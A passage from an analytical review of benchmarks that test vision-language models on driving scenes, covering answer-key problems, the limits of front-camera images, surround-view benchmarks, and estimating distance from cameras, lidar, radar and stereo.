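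The Drive-P2D results suggest a less flattering explanation. When the prompt included one worked example, LLaVA 7B and Llama 11B, which come from different developers, both scored exactly 65.34% on choosing an action in high-risk scenes. On all scenes they scored 34.34% and 34.12%. Most likely, both gave nearly the same answer every time, presumably "slow down". If so, GPT-4.1's 71.75% in high-risk scenes is only about six points better than always slowing down. On the full set, GPT-4.1 scored about 23 points better than that, so it must have got something useful from the images there.

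Al Maruf and colleagues reported a similar problem in their own benchmark. A hazard appears in 89% of its images, and three models scored between 88.0% and 89.2% when asked whether one was present, no better than always answering yes. The model with the best accuracy on severity missed all 58 high-severity cases.

Tang and colleagues also measured whether models that answered the perception questions about an image correctly tended to get the decisions right too. For the two Qwen models they analysed, the correlations were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that VLMs struggle to turn perception into decisions. That may be true, but the correlations could also be weak because the right action depends on things the photograph doesn't show, such as the car's speed, its route or the traffic behind it. In that case, recognising more of the photograph wouldn't help, and even a perfect reasoner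 would show little correlation. Random errors in the answer key would weaken the correlations further. The correlations involving the scene tasks cover only BDD100K images, since no others have both kinds of question.

### Pairs of similar scenes

Tang and colleagues collected 60 pairs of near-duplicates for a separate test, in which a model chooses the best action for each image. They compared the joint accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model got both images right) with the square of its accuracy on single images. If p is the accuracy on single images, and is the same for both halves of the pairs, then

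P(both right) = p² + cov

where cov is the covariance between being right on one image and being right on the other. It is zero if the errors are independent, and negative if success on one image tends to go with failure on the other.

Repeating an answer produces a negative covariance when the two images have different correct answers. Suppose "slow down" is right for one image and "drive straight" for the other, and a model always chooses "slow down". It gets one image right in every pair, so its single accuracy is 50%, which squares to 25%, but its joint accuracy is zero. LLaVA 7B came close to this, getting 44.64% of the single images right but no complete pairs. Repeating an answer would raise the joint accuracy when both images have the same correct answer, so most of the pairs probably have different answers.

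Tang and colleagues interpret low joint scores as evidence that models rely on irrelevant cues instead of reasoning about causes. The test suggests that some small models barely changed their answers when the relevant detail changed. But a model may also have failed to detect the detail, which would be a failure of perception. The squared baseline can also be too high for a model that favors one answer. A cautious model might get 80% of the "slow down" pictures right and 20% of the others, for a single accuracy of 50%. Even if its errors were independent, its expected joint accuracy would be 16%, not the baseline's 25%.

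The sample is also very small. All the published scores are multiples of 1/56 or 1/112, so they seem to cover 56 pairs rather than 60, and one pair moves a joint score by about 1.8 points. LLaVA 72B did best with 21.43%, or 12 pairs, while Qwen 72B and Gemma 27B got six each. If a model's true rate were 20%, its score would have a standard error of about five points. LLaVA 7B's result is convincing, because squaring its single accuracy gives an expected 11 or so pairs and it got none. Llama 90B got seven pairs against an expected six or so, a difference too small to tell us much. The results for this test don't include the two commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

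### Questions that need more than the photograph

Many Drive-P2D questions suit a still image. Rain, snow and darkness are usually visible, and so is the colour of a traffic light, although a flashing yellow light looks the same as a steady one. Object-1 is also suitable because its wording limits it to the most important object "in the image". This excludes a cyclist in the blind spot, who may matter more.

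Decision-1 has no such restriction. Tang and colleagues ask for the best choice in the current situation, and the options are driving straight, slowing down or making an emergency stop, turning left, turning right, changing lanes and staying still. Judging whether to change lanes requires the missing rear view, and the option doesn't specify left or right. The choice between driving straight and turning also depends on where the driver wants to go, which no camera records, so an annotator who marks "drive straight" at an empty junction has assumed a destination.

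In the template for Decision-2, the question is "If you speed up, what level of risk will be faced?" The model doesn't know how fast the car is already going. A car's stopping distance is roughly

s = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 37 metres from 60 km/h. If a pedestrian is crossing 25 metres ahead, the first driver has room to spare and the second can't stop in time, but the photograph could be the same. All three datasets have GPS or other motion data from which someone could estimate the speed, so for many questions Tang and colleagues could have supplied the missing number in a few words of text.

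The risk scale has a related problem. One of its examples of severe risk is a pedestrian who "suddenly appears", but a still image can't show whether someone has just appeared or was already standing there. An experienced driver who sees a person in mid-stride between two parked cars may reasonably guess that they have just appeared, but the driver can't observe the motion. Al Maruf and colleagues also rated severity from single images, but they state that their labels don't estimate time to collision or collision probability, because those estimates would require data on motion and on the ego vehicle.

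A model that recognises any of these gaps can't report it, because the decision templates don't include "cannot tell". Other tasks include "There is no traffic light" and "None of the above", but these are claims about the scene and don't express doubt. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a model should abstain when the images don't support an answer. On Drive-P2D it has to guess, and it gets full credit if the guess matches the key. A "cannot tell" option would be easy to add. The prompts in *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026), another set of single-frame driving questions, include "insufficient_evidence" as the answer to choose when the image doesn't support a confident decision.

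### What one photograph can show about a model's errors

Tang and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering, and sorted the flaws into nine types. Some are flaws in a single piece of reasoning, while others describe how a model behaves across many inputs and can't be established from one answer.

| Error type | What an annotator can check with one photograph |
|---|---|
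| Logical reasoning error | Whether the reasoning contradicts itself, the traffic rules or something visible |
| Semantic feature omission | Missed signs or brake lights; a flashing indicator may be dark at that instant, and a gesture may take several frames |
| Hallucination | Invented objects inside the frame, but not whether a claim about a car behind is true |
| Modality imbalance (relying too much on text or on the image) | Very little without repeating the question with a different image or none |
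| Spatial relation misjudgment | Left, right and often which object is nearer, but not exact distances |
| Limited logical inference (ignoring the wider scene) | Whether the model ignored something relevant inside the frame |
| Generalization deficit (failing on rare scenes) | A single failure; the pattern requires many rare and ordinary scenes |
| Decision boundary instability (small changes flip the answer) | Nothing without slightly altered versions of the image |
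| Target priority misjudgment | Whether the model ranked two visible concerns wrongly, such as a pedestrian and keeping up speed |

Tang and colleagues found that logical errors were the most common type in both Qwen models they analysed, and that omissions and hallucinations were the next two most common. Annotators can make most of these judgements from a still image, so this is one of the better-founded results. The finding that the 7B model showed decision boundary instability and the 72B model did not is weaker, unless the annotators compared answers to several versions of an image.

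The answer key also affects the error labels. To label reasoning on a large scale, Tang and colleagues trained a 7B analyzer model that receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reasoning. Suppose the correct answer is "change lanes", but the tested model responds that it will slow down because the image doesn't show whether the next lane is clear. The reasoning is sound, but the analyzer may well label it a logical error because it doesn't lead to the answer in the key. The label "limited logical inference" has a different problem. Tang and colleagues define it as deciding from insufficient local evidence without considering the broader scene, but a model that chooses a lane change from a front image can hardly avoid relying on insufficient local evidence.

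The analyzer was trained on 1,500 pieces of reasoning, with 180 kept for testing. It matched the human labels exactly in 65.36% of cases and missed them altogether in 23.13%. GPT-4.1 matched them exactly in 48.09%. The analyzer may be good enough to estimate which errors are common, but not to judge a single answer.

### The case for single-image benchmarks

Low cost is one good reason for researchers to keep building tests this way. A 20-second nuScenes scene contains about 1,440 camera images (12 a second from each of six cameras), whereas a Drive-P2D question needs one. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) used 520 front-camera images from BDD100K and nuScenes for 26,788 yes-or-no questions. It computed the answers from existing labels and ran six open models on a single RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card. A university group with little money could repeat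 that work. A front-camera image is also good evidence for some of the paper's questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and two groups that run the same model should get nearly the same result. When choosing benchmarks for *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, the Qwen team preferred multiple-choice tests or tests that a language model grades. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, also chose closed questions because they considered open-ended answers on broad tasks insufficient for complex driving. Tang and colleagues admit that the format may underestimate models that would give a richer explanation in their own words, and may encourage models to favour certain answers. Guessing is also a concern, since *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* reports that VLMs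 often give plausible answers even when the image is degraded or missing.

Single images also let evaluators test models on more places. Cars with six cameras and a lidar have recorded few cities, but ordinary road photographs exist almost everywhere. Al Maruf and colleagues could test models on rickshaws, roadside markets and informal crossings because they needed only existing pictures from Bangladesh. A single image also works with nearly every VLM, including older ones that take only one picture at a time.

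The British theory test for learner drivers is divided similarly. Multiple-choice questions cover rules and signs, while the hazard perception part uses video clips because candidates have to respond as a hazard develops. Drive-P2D includes both kinds of question but uses only still images.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including the missing sensors and video, and write that nobody should use the benchmark to decide whether a driving system is roadworthy. They do conclude, however, that the decision-making of current VLMs is insufficient for real-world deployment. The errors on traffic lights and roadworks support that conclusion for the models of 2025. The low scores on the risk of speeding up support it less, since a careful human who didn't know the car's speed might not have done much better.

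## Road users outside the front camera's view

The front camera has a 70-degree field of view on the nuScenes cars and a 90-degree one on KITTI's, which cover 19% and 25% of the full circle around the car. A test that uses only front-camera images leaves out everything in the rest of the circle, and a sharper image or a better model can't recover it.

### How close a car can be without appearing

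Suppose another car is in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side of the camera. It enters the picture only when it is at least

x = d / tan(θ/2)

ahead of the camera, where d is the sideways distance and θ is the field of view. For the 70-degree camera that is 5 metres. (This treats the car as a point on its centre line. Its near side appears about a metre earlier.) The table also includes a 120-degree camera, a width that matters for a benchmark described below.

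| Field of view | Share of the circle | A car 3.5 m to the side appears at | A crossing car on a collision course never appears if it is faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | 19% | 5.0 m ahead | 0.7 times the ego vehicle's speed |
| 90° | 25% | 3.5 m ahead | the ego vehicle's speed |
| 120° | 33% | 2.0 m ahead | 1.7 times the ego vehicle's speed |

For a lane change, the car that matters most is usually behind or alongside. A car travelling 10 km/h faster than the ego vehicle takes almost 13 seconds to get from 30 metres behind it to 5 metres ahead, and a 70-degree front camera doesn't capture it during that time. The car appears in the image only after it has passed, when it is no longer the main danger.

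Merging onto a motorway poses a similar problem at higher speed. If the ego vehicle joins at 80 km/h and the traffic is moving at 110 km/h, a car 33 metres behind will draw level in four seconds. nuScenes has no motorway recordings, so a benchmark builder can't use it to test merging, even with all six cameras.

Junctions are less obvious, because one might expect a camera to pick up crossing traffic from a distance. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, at constant speeds v_ego and v_other, and will collide in t seconds. The ego vehicle is v_ego · t from the crossing and the other car is v_other · t from it, so the angle β between the ego vehicle's heading and the other car satisfies

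tan β = v_other / v_ego

The time cancels out, so the angle stays the same until the collision, and a car that starts outside the picture stays outside it. With the ego vehicle at 50 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, β is about 39 degrees, just beyond the 35 degrees that a 70-degree camera covers on each side. Video from the front camera wouldn't help, since the car isn't in the earlier frames either.

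The front camera shows even less of the crossing road when the driver has stopped at the line. If the crossing lane is 5 metres ahead of the camera, an image with a 70-degree field of view shows 3.5 metres of it on each side, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in a quarter of a second. When the car is reversing, the front camera shows none of the road the car is about to cover.

### MVDriveBench

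*Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* introduces MVDriveBench, a benchmark for situations like these. It has 4,303 questions on 2,418 short videos, each showing six synchronised camera views in a two-by-three grid.

The videos come from PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA that is about 300 times as long as nuScenes. *CROWD* (2026), which compares driving datasets, lists it at 1,727 hours of 20-second clips from seven cameras, recorded in 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. NVIDIA now counts 310,895 clips, all with lidar and about half with radar.

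The terms are stricter than those of the three older datasets. The licence on NVIDIA's page for a converted subset, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, lasts twelve months and covers only the development of automated driving with NVIDIA technology. Users may not share the data or make derivative works, and they must treat benchmarking results that relate to the dataset as confidential.

MVDriveBench used a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, to choose its clips. The model saw only the front view, and a clip was kept if the model judged that a driver would need the other cameras, for example to check a blind spot before changing lanes. A model then analysed each six-view video, describing where objects were, how they moved and which appeared in more than one view, and used this analysis to write twelve questions with answers. MVDriveBench capped the number of clips for each type of manoeuvre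 so that common ones wouldn't dominate, and people removed faulty questions. If every video started with twelve questions, about 15% of the questions were kept.

The questions fall into twelve types in three groups. Four types concern motion, such as tracking an object or judging the relative motion of two vehicles. Five concern the scene across several views, including risks, intentions and whether objects in different views match. The last three cover driving plans, what would happen if something were different, and whether a manoeuvre was reasonable.

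The team tested 23 models and also reports a human score. The table shows a selection, including all five models built or adapted for driving or for robots, which the team calls specialist models.

| | All questions, six views | All questions, front view only | Motion, six views | Planning, six views | Planning, front view only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 88.5 | not reported | 86.7 | 95.9 | not reported |
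| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 | 94.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.3 | 78.4 | 66.1 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 74.7 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 65.1 | 54.1 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT (specialist) | 54.4 | 44.9 | 32.4 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B (specialist) | 51.3 | 42.9 | 34.0 | 95.9 | 94.2 |
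| ReCogDrive-VLM-8B (specialist) | 47.3 | 44.4 | 28.8 | 97.8 | 94.2 |
| MiMoEmbodied-7B (specialist) | 47.3 | 42.8 | 29.8 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B (specialist) | 45.7 | 44.1 | 28.1 | 98.6 | 97.0 |

GPT-5.5 came first but scored 8.4 points below the human score, and almost 18 points below it on motion. The specialist models did far worse overall, with scores between 45.7 and 54.4. They are also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so size may explain much of the difference.

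Four of the five specialists scored above 95 on planning, while all five averaged between 28 and 34 on motion. Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 98.6 on planning, higher than the humans' 95.9. A model that can't tell how the surrounding cars are moving has little basis for a plan. The team concludes that these models rely on general assumptions about driving, such as that slowing down is sensible, and the scores support this. A model can apparently guess most of the planning answers, so a high planning score on MVDriveBench isn't evidence that it checked the road.

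### The same questions with only the front view

As a control, MVDriveBench reran the models with only the front view. Most large open models lost about 15 points, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 17. MVDriveBench takes these drops as evidence that its questions depend strongly on the other cameras.

The best models' results don't fit that conclusion. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.1. On questions about consistency between views, which should be impossible to answer without the other views, GPT-5.5 fell from 76.7 to 76.5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 78.0 to 87.3.

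One possible reason is that the "front view" here is unusually wide, at 120 degrees according to the file names in NVIDIA's subset. The camera can't show a car behind, but it picks up a car in the next lane at 2 metres ahead instead of 5. The control therefore probably understates what a model would lose with a nuScenes front image.

The other likely reason is that many answers are easy to guess. Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5-27B and MiMoEmbodied-7B all scored exactly 14.6 on consistency between views with all six cameras, most likely because each gave the same answer to nearly every question. If these are yes-or-no questions, always giving the opposite answer would score about 85, higher than GPT-5.5. InternVL3-78B's fall from 91.1 to 40.5 without the other cameras might then partly reflect a switch from "yes" to "no" rather than the loss of an ability to match objects.

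Testing people with only the front view would help to separate these explanations. If they also scored in the high seventies, answering the questions would depend less on the other cameras than the team intended. If their score dropped to 50, GPT-5.5 would be getting its answers from patterns in the questions. The team estimated what share of each question type needs several views, and found that models score lower on the types with a larger share. Those estimates also mean that some questions don't need several views.

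In the selection step, Qwen3.5-397B could judge whether a clip needed other cameras only from hints in the front view, such as a lane change or a junction. If the ego vehicle drives straight on while a cyclist rides close beside it, the front view may contain no hint, and the clip is likely to be left out. MVDriveBench is therefore weak on road users whose presence can't be inferred from the front view, and more checking of the questions wouldn't fix this.

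Qwen3.5-397B, which is also one of the tested models, lost 15.1 points without the other views. Some of that drop could come from choosing clips that were hard for this model to interpret from the front view. But this can't be the main explanation, because InternVL3-78B, from a different developer, lost 15.6 points.

The scoring also relies on a model. A program marks the yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, but Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, grades the short and open-ended ones against the reference answer and its reasoning. It grades without the video, so it cannot check whether the reference answer is wrong or whether an answer the reference doesn't mention is correct.

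### The link with driving in simulation

To check whether question-and-answer scores predict how models drive, the MVDriveBench team tested specialist models in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and renders new camera images as the car moves. The test is closed-loop, meaning each decision affects what the model receives next. The team reports that models with higher MVDriveBench scores generally drove more safely. The two best specialists on the questions, MiMo-VL-7B-SFT and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, had safety scores of 0.90 and 0.89.

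The evidence for this link is thin. The comparison seems to cover only five models, and the team gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of simulated scenes. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The team also excluded a sixth model, Alpamayo-R1-10B, as an outlier, explaining that training on driving paths improved its actions but made it worse at answering questions. That model is a fairly natural counterexample to the claim, because developers who want a car to drive well will train it on driving paths.

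AlpaSim is also a limited test of awareness of the sides and rear. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as the model's fault, but not rear ones. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the model pulls out in front of a fast car in that version, the car doesn't brake and hits the model from behind, but the collision doesn't count against it.

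Gao and colleagues' driving system came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge, although they built it on a vision network for front cameras. In their 433 test scenes, it caused only about three side collisions per run. Good results in AlpaSim evidently don't require a rear camera. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 uses four cameras by default, none facing backwards.

The Lao Siji system hit crossing or oncoming vehicles in nine of its ten front collisions during left turns, and crossing traffic in eight of twelve at stops or when setting off from a stop line. The front camera's limited view could explain this pattern, but so could haste. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human driver's timing, their system was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds.

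A safety score can also reward a car for hardly moving. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* makes this point about a model called DriveWAM, which had a good AlpaSim score of 0.53 for at-fault incidents but completed only 35% of its route. A convincing version of the MVDriveBench comparison would include more models, report progress along with safety, and count rear collisions caused by lane changes.

### Whether models know which camera to use

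Giving a model six images doesn't ensure that it uses the right one. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (University of Waterloo, June 2026) tested this with 122 questions on 73 nuScenes scenes. The researchers searched the dataset's labels for possible conflicts, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car cutting in, and had people check which camera gave the clearest evidence. For the few questions that no camera supported, the correct choice was "None".

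In the first test, a model received six images and named the camera. In the second, it received only the correct image and answered a question about it. The third test combined both tasks.

| | Names the right camera | Answers correctly, given the right image | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.6% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemini | 74.1% | 89.3% | 68.8% |
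| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| InternVL3 | 61.5% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6% | 78.7% | 8.4% |

(The last two columns are for multiple-choice answers. Scores for answers in the models' own words were lower.)

These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the questions are about the front. The group's percentages for each region imply 88 questions about the front, 26 about the sides, 2 about the rear and 6 with no supporting camera. If "front" means the front camera alone, a program that always chose it would score about 72%. Gemini scores only two points higher, and the open models score lower.

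Claude named the right camera for 97% of the front questions but only 46% of the side questions. GPT-5.4 scored 54% on the side questions and Gemini 58%. With 26 side questions, the standard error is about ten points, so the differences between the three models could be chance, but the gap between front and side is far too large to be. Part of that gap may arise because neighbouring cameras can show parts of the same vehicle. The nuScenes cameras' fields of view add up to 460 degrees, so they overlap by about 100 degrees in total.

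The Waterloo group interprets the lower scores in the combined test as a sign that finding the right view is a major bottleneck. But requiring two correct answers would lower scores anyway. Claude's scores on the two parts, 0.826 and 0.893, multiply to 0.738, which is almost exactly its combined score. Combining the parts therefore doesn't seem to add difficulty, and the drop alone doesn't show that choosing the wrong camera led to wrong answers.

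The group also reports that in 192 of 732 cases, models chose the right option "despite selecting the wrong evidence source". This figure needs similar care because it combines the first two tests, and in the second test the model had already received the correct image. A model that named the wrong camera in the first test and then answered correctly in the second hasn't necessarily guessed.

The main limitation, which the group acknowledges, is that each question has a single correct camera. The builders excluded questions for which no single view was clearly best. This makes scoring easy, but it rules out many lane changes, which depend on several views at once. There are also only two questions about the rear, too few to draw conclusions about overtaking cars.

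### What more cameras repair

*NuPlanQA* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of extra cameras more directly. It uses about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on recordings from nuPlan, written by GPT-4o and checked by people. The paper also introduces a model that merges the camera images into a map-like view from above. This model scored 71.4% with a single front image and 76.2% with one image from each camera. On questions from the driver's perspective, such as what to do next, the score rose from 72.6% to 79.5%. Adding about 1.5 seconds of earlier frames to the front view raised the overall score only to 72.4%, while using all cameras and earlier frames raised it to 78.7%. These results come from one model designed for several cameras, so other models may benefit less.

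The gain can be much smaller for planning a path. In *SV-WAM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same planner with one front camera, three front-facing cameras and six cameras all round. On NAVSIMv2, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic, the versions scored 89.3, 90.5 and 91.0 respectively. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions hardly changed, at 98.4, 98.7 and 98.6. Wang and colleagues argue that side and rear views are critical for lane changes, merges and turns, and the geometry supports this. But lane changes are a small part of driving, so an average over ordinary scenes can hide a large difference in a few dangerous ones. A separate score for lane changes and merges would show whether the extra views make a large difference there.

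Adding the side and rear images to a nuScenes benchmark makes questions such as "Is there a car alongside?" answerable, so a model that says "no" without looking to the side can be marked wrong. BDD100K would need new recordings, but these don't require a research car with six cameras. *CROWD* lists an Indian dataset, IDD-X, with 85 hours of driving filmed to the front and rear.

Front and rear cameras alone leave gaps at the sides, where a vehicle disappears from one view before it enters the other. *Front-to-Back* (2026) tests whether a model can match vehicles across this gap, using 500 cases from South African recordings. The model receives an image with one vehicle ahead marked and has to pick out the same vehicle among several that later appear behind. Matching by colour and shape is difficult because a car looks quite different from the front than from the back, and traffic often includes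 several similar cars.

Six still images also contain no motion. The Waterloo group found its braking events by calculating deceleration from the nuScenes labels over many frames, then gave the models images from a single moment. Such images may show brake lights, but not how hard the car is braking. They also don't show how fast traffic is approaching from behind. Suppose the rear camera shows a car 30 metres back in the lane the driver wants to enter. If it is travelling at the same speed as the ego vehicle, the gap will stay the same. If it is 30 km/h faster, it will be alongside in 3.6 seconds. The six images could be identical in both cases, but it is safe to pull out only in the first.

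## Distance and speed without lidar or radar

In the lane-change example above, the rear image measures neither the 30 metres between the two cars nor their speeds. Estimating a distance from an image requires other information, usually the known size of an object.

### Estimating distance from size

If an object of true height H appears h pixels tall in an image, its distance is

Z = f · H / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Geiger and colleagues give an original image width of 1,392 pixels and a lens angle of about 90 degrees for KITTI, so f is about 696 / tan 45°, or roughly 700 pixels. (The exact values are in the calibration files.) A pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away therefore appears about 40 pixels tall.

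The formula's accuracy depends on the assumed height. If software assumes this pedestrian is 10 cm taller, it places them 1.8 metres further away. A child 1.2 metres tall also appears 40 pixels tall at only 21 metres. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a car at 45 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, so it would stop in time for the adult but not for the child.

An image contains other cues, such as a child's proportions or the point where the feet touch the road. KITTI's cameras sit 1.65 metres above the road, so on flat ground a point 30 metres away appears about 39 pixels below the horizon. But if the car's nose tips by one degree under braking, everything in the image shifts by about 12 pixels. Software that doesn't correct for the tilt would then estimate the distance as 23 or 44 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

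Both methods require the focal length, which BDD100K doesn't provide and which varies between cameras in nuScenes. A pedestrian looks much larger in a 70-degree front image than in a 110-degree rear image from the same distance, so a model that isn't told which camera took the picture can easily get the scale wrong.

### What lidar and radar add

Lidar measures distance to within about 2 cm on both the KITTI and nuScenes cars, without assuming anything about an object's size. But its beams spread out, so few of them hit a distant object. Caesar and colleagues report up to 12,000 lidar points on an object 3 metres away, but no more than 100 at 80 metres.

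The table compares the methods for a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. The figures are calculated from the published sensor specifications, assuming evenly spaced beams. The stereo column is explained below.

| Distance | Height in a KITTI image | Error from a 10 cm mistake about height | Stereo error from a 1-pixel mismatch | KITTI lidar beams on the pedestrian | nuScenes lidar beams on the pedestrian |
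|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 119 pixels | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | about 23 | 7 or 8 |
| 30 m | 40 pixels | 1.8 m | 2.4 m | about 8 | 2 or 3 |
| 60 m | 20 pixels | 3.5 m | 9.5 m | about 4 | 1 |

Two or three rows of lidar points on an object 30 metres away give its distance accurately, but they may not be enough to tell a pedestrian from a signpost, which a camera does better.

Radar would settle the lane-change example with a single reading. If a car approaches at speed v, the frequency of the echo shifts by

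Δ = 2 · v · F / c

where F is the radar's frequency and c the speed of light. The nuScenes radars operate at 77 GHz, so a closing speed of 30 km/h shifts the echo by about 4,300 Hz, while a car that keeps pace causes no shift. Caesar and colleagues list a speed accuracy of 0.1 km/h. Radar returns are even sparser than lidar points, with at most about ten per object at 50 metres.

### What stereo and video can recover

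Stereo pairs like KITTI's remove the need to guess an object's size. If the cameras are a distance B apart and the object shifts by d pixels between the two images, then

Z = f · B / d

KITTI's stereo cameras are 54 cm apart, so an object 30 metres away shifts by about 13 pixels between the two images. The error in estimated distance grows with the square of the distance, so the stereo column in the table gets worse quickly. Good software can match the images to a fraction of a pixel, so real errors are often smaller.

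Video can work in a similar way, because a moving car photographs the scene from a series of positions. If the car drives 5 metres towards a stationary pedestrian, whose image grows from 40 to 48 pixels, the pedestrian was about 30 metres away at the start. This calculation requires knowing the car's own speed, and it gives the wrong answer if the pedestrian is also moving along the road.

Without that speed, extra frames may help very little. In *Pumpire*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed two stickers in each of 100 indoor and outdoor scenes, measured the distance between them with a tape, and had 3D-reconstruction models estimate it. In the 76 scenes they classed as normal, the best single-image model came within 5% of the true distance 31.0% of the time, and the best ten-frame model 30.5%. Three models that also received readings from a depth sensor reached 54%, 63% and 64%.

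This comparison somewhat favours the sensor, because Chen and colleagues counted a scene as normal if the sensor's own readings were consistent. In the other 24 scenes, which had difficult features such as glass and reflective surfaces, the raw sensor was wrong by 4 metres on average and the best image models by less than 0.2 metres.

*Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026) reports a smaller outdoor test in which a system that combined lidar with a VLM had an average distance error of 0.20 metres, compared with 2.05 metres for a rule of thumb based on the image. A good depth-estimation model might have narrowed the gap.

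### Cameras and lidar on nuScenes

The nuScenes detection benchmark allows for cameras' weakness in judging distance. KITTI-style scoring requires a predicted box to overlap the true one, so a prediction for a pedestrian can fail if it is slightly too near or too far. nuScenes instead measures the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground and averages the results over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detector that misplaces the pedestrian by 1.8 metres, as in the example above, fails at the first two tolerances and passes at the other two.

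Caesar and colleagues report that, soon after nuScenes was released, newer lidar detectors beat the best initial score by 40% and newer camera detectors by 81%. Those results are now dated, but they show that the first camera baselines were a poor guide to what cameras could do.

Accuracy on questions asked in words differs surprisingly little between sensors. *NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested systems that first detected objects and then answered questions about them. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

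| Input | All | Existence | Counting | Object type | Status | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 53.4 | 79.6 | 17.2 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 66.9 |
| Six cameras | 57.9 | 84.2 | 20.4 | 51.2 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
| Lidar | 59.5 | 84.8 | 20.8 | 52.3 | 59.8 | 70.0 |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.4 | 85.4 | 22.2 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| True labels, no boxes | 70.8 | 91.2 | 38.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
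| True labels and boxes | 84.3 | 97.4 | 46.2 | 88.2 | 96.8 | 91.0 |

Lidar scored only 1.6 points higher than the cameras. This may be because most of the questions need little information about distance. None requires an answer in metres, and one, for example, is about what is to the front left of a stopped bus.

But those directions depend on distance, because Qian and colleagues computed them from the positions of the 3D boxes on the ground. Suppose the bus is 30 metres ahead and a pedestrian is 2 metres to its left. The answer key puts the pedestrian to the "front left" of the bus if they are 32 metres ahead, and to the "back left" if they are 28 metres ahead. A camera-based system has to judge that difference in distance correctly from the image.

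The last two rows confirm that position matters. When the system already had the correct object labels, adding the true boxes raised its accuracy by 13.5 points, and by 27 points on questions about object type. A box also contains an object's size and heading, so the gain can't all be credited to distance. Still, it seems wrong to infer that the questions need little range information.

More likely, the gap is small because these systems made poor use of positions. Adding detected boxes to the lidar system lowered its score from 59.5% to 58.9%, and Qian and colleagues suspect that errors in the boxes partly caused the drop. The camera system also had some range information, because it estimated a depth for each pixel. The two systems used different detectors too, so the 1.6-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

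Lidar's biggest lead over the cameras, 5.1 points, was on status questions, such as whether a car is moving or parked. Lidar detectors on nuScenes often combine several successive scans, so this lead may come more from seeing changes over time than from measuring distance.

### How well vision-language models judge distance

*SURDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests VLMs on single nuScenes images. It includes only clearly visible objects and excludes images with several objects of the same class, so it should be obvious which object a question is about. In one task, the model chooses among three distance ranges, such as 15 to 18, 19 to 23 or 24 to 31 metres. In two others, it judges which of two objects is closer to the camera, or whether one is in front of or behind the other.

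| Model | Distance range | Which is closer | Front or behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 34.27 | 8.76 | 11.89 |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 11.57 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.97 | 69.30 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44.00 | 58.05 | 14.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.68 | 17.84 | 10.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training on the tasks | 69.84 | 49.30 | 8.54 |

(Random answers score about 10% on the last two tasks despite having three options, probably because a model has to answer more than one version of each question correctly.)

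GPT-4o's 2.49% can't reflect how well it judges distance, because guessing would have scored 34%. Most likely it didn't answer in the strict format that Guo and colleagues required. Gemini, oddly, did well at choosing the closer object but badly at "front or behind", although both depend on the same two distances. The wording may explain much of the drop, because the benchmark defines the object farther from the camera as the one in front, whereas many people would call that object "behind".

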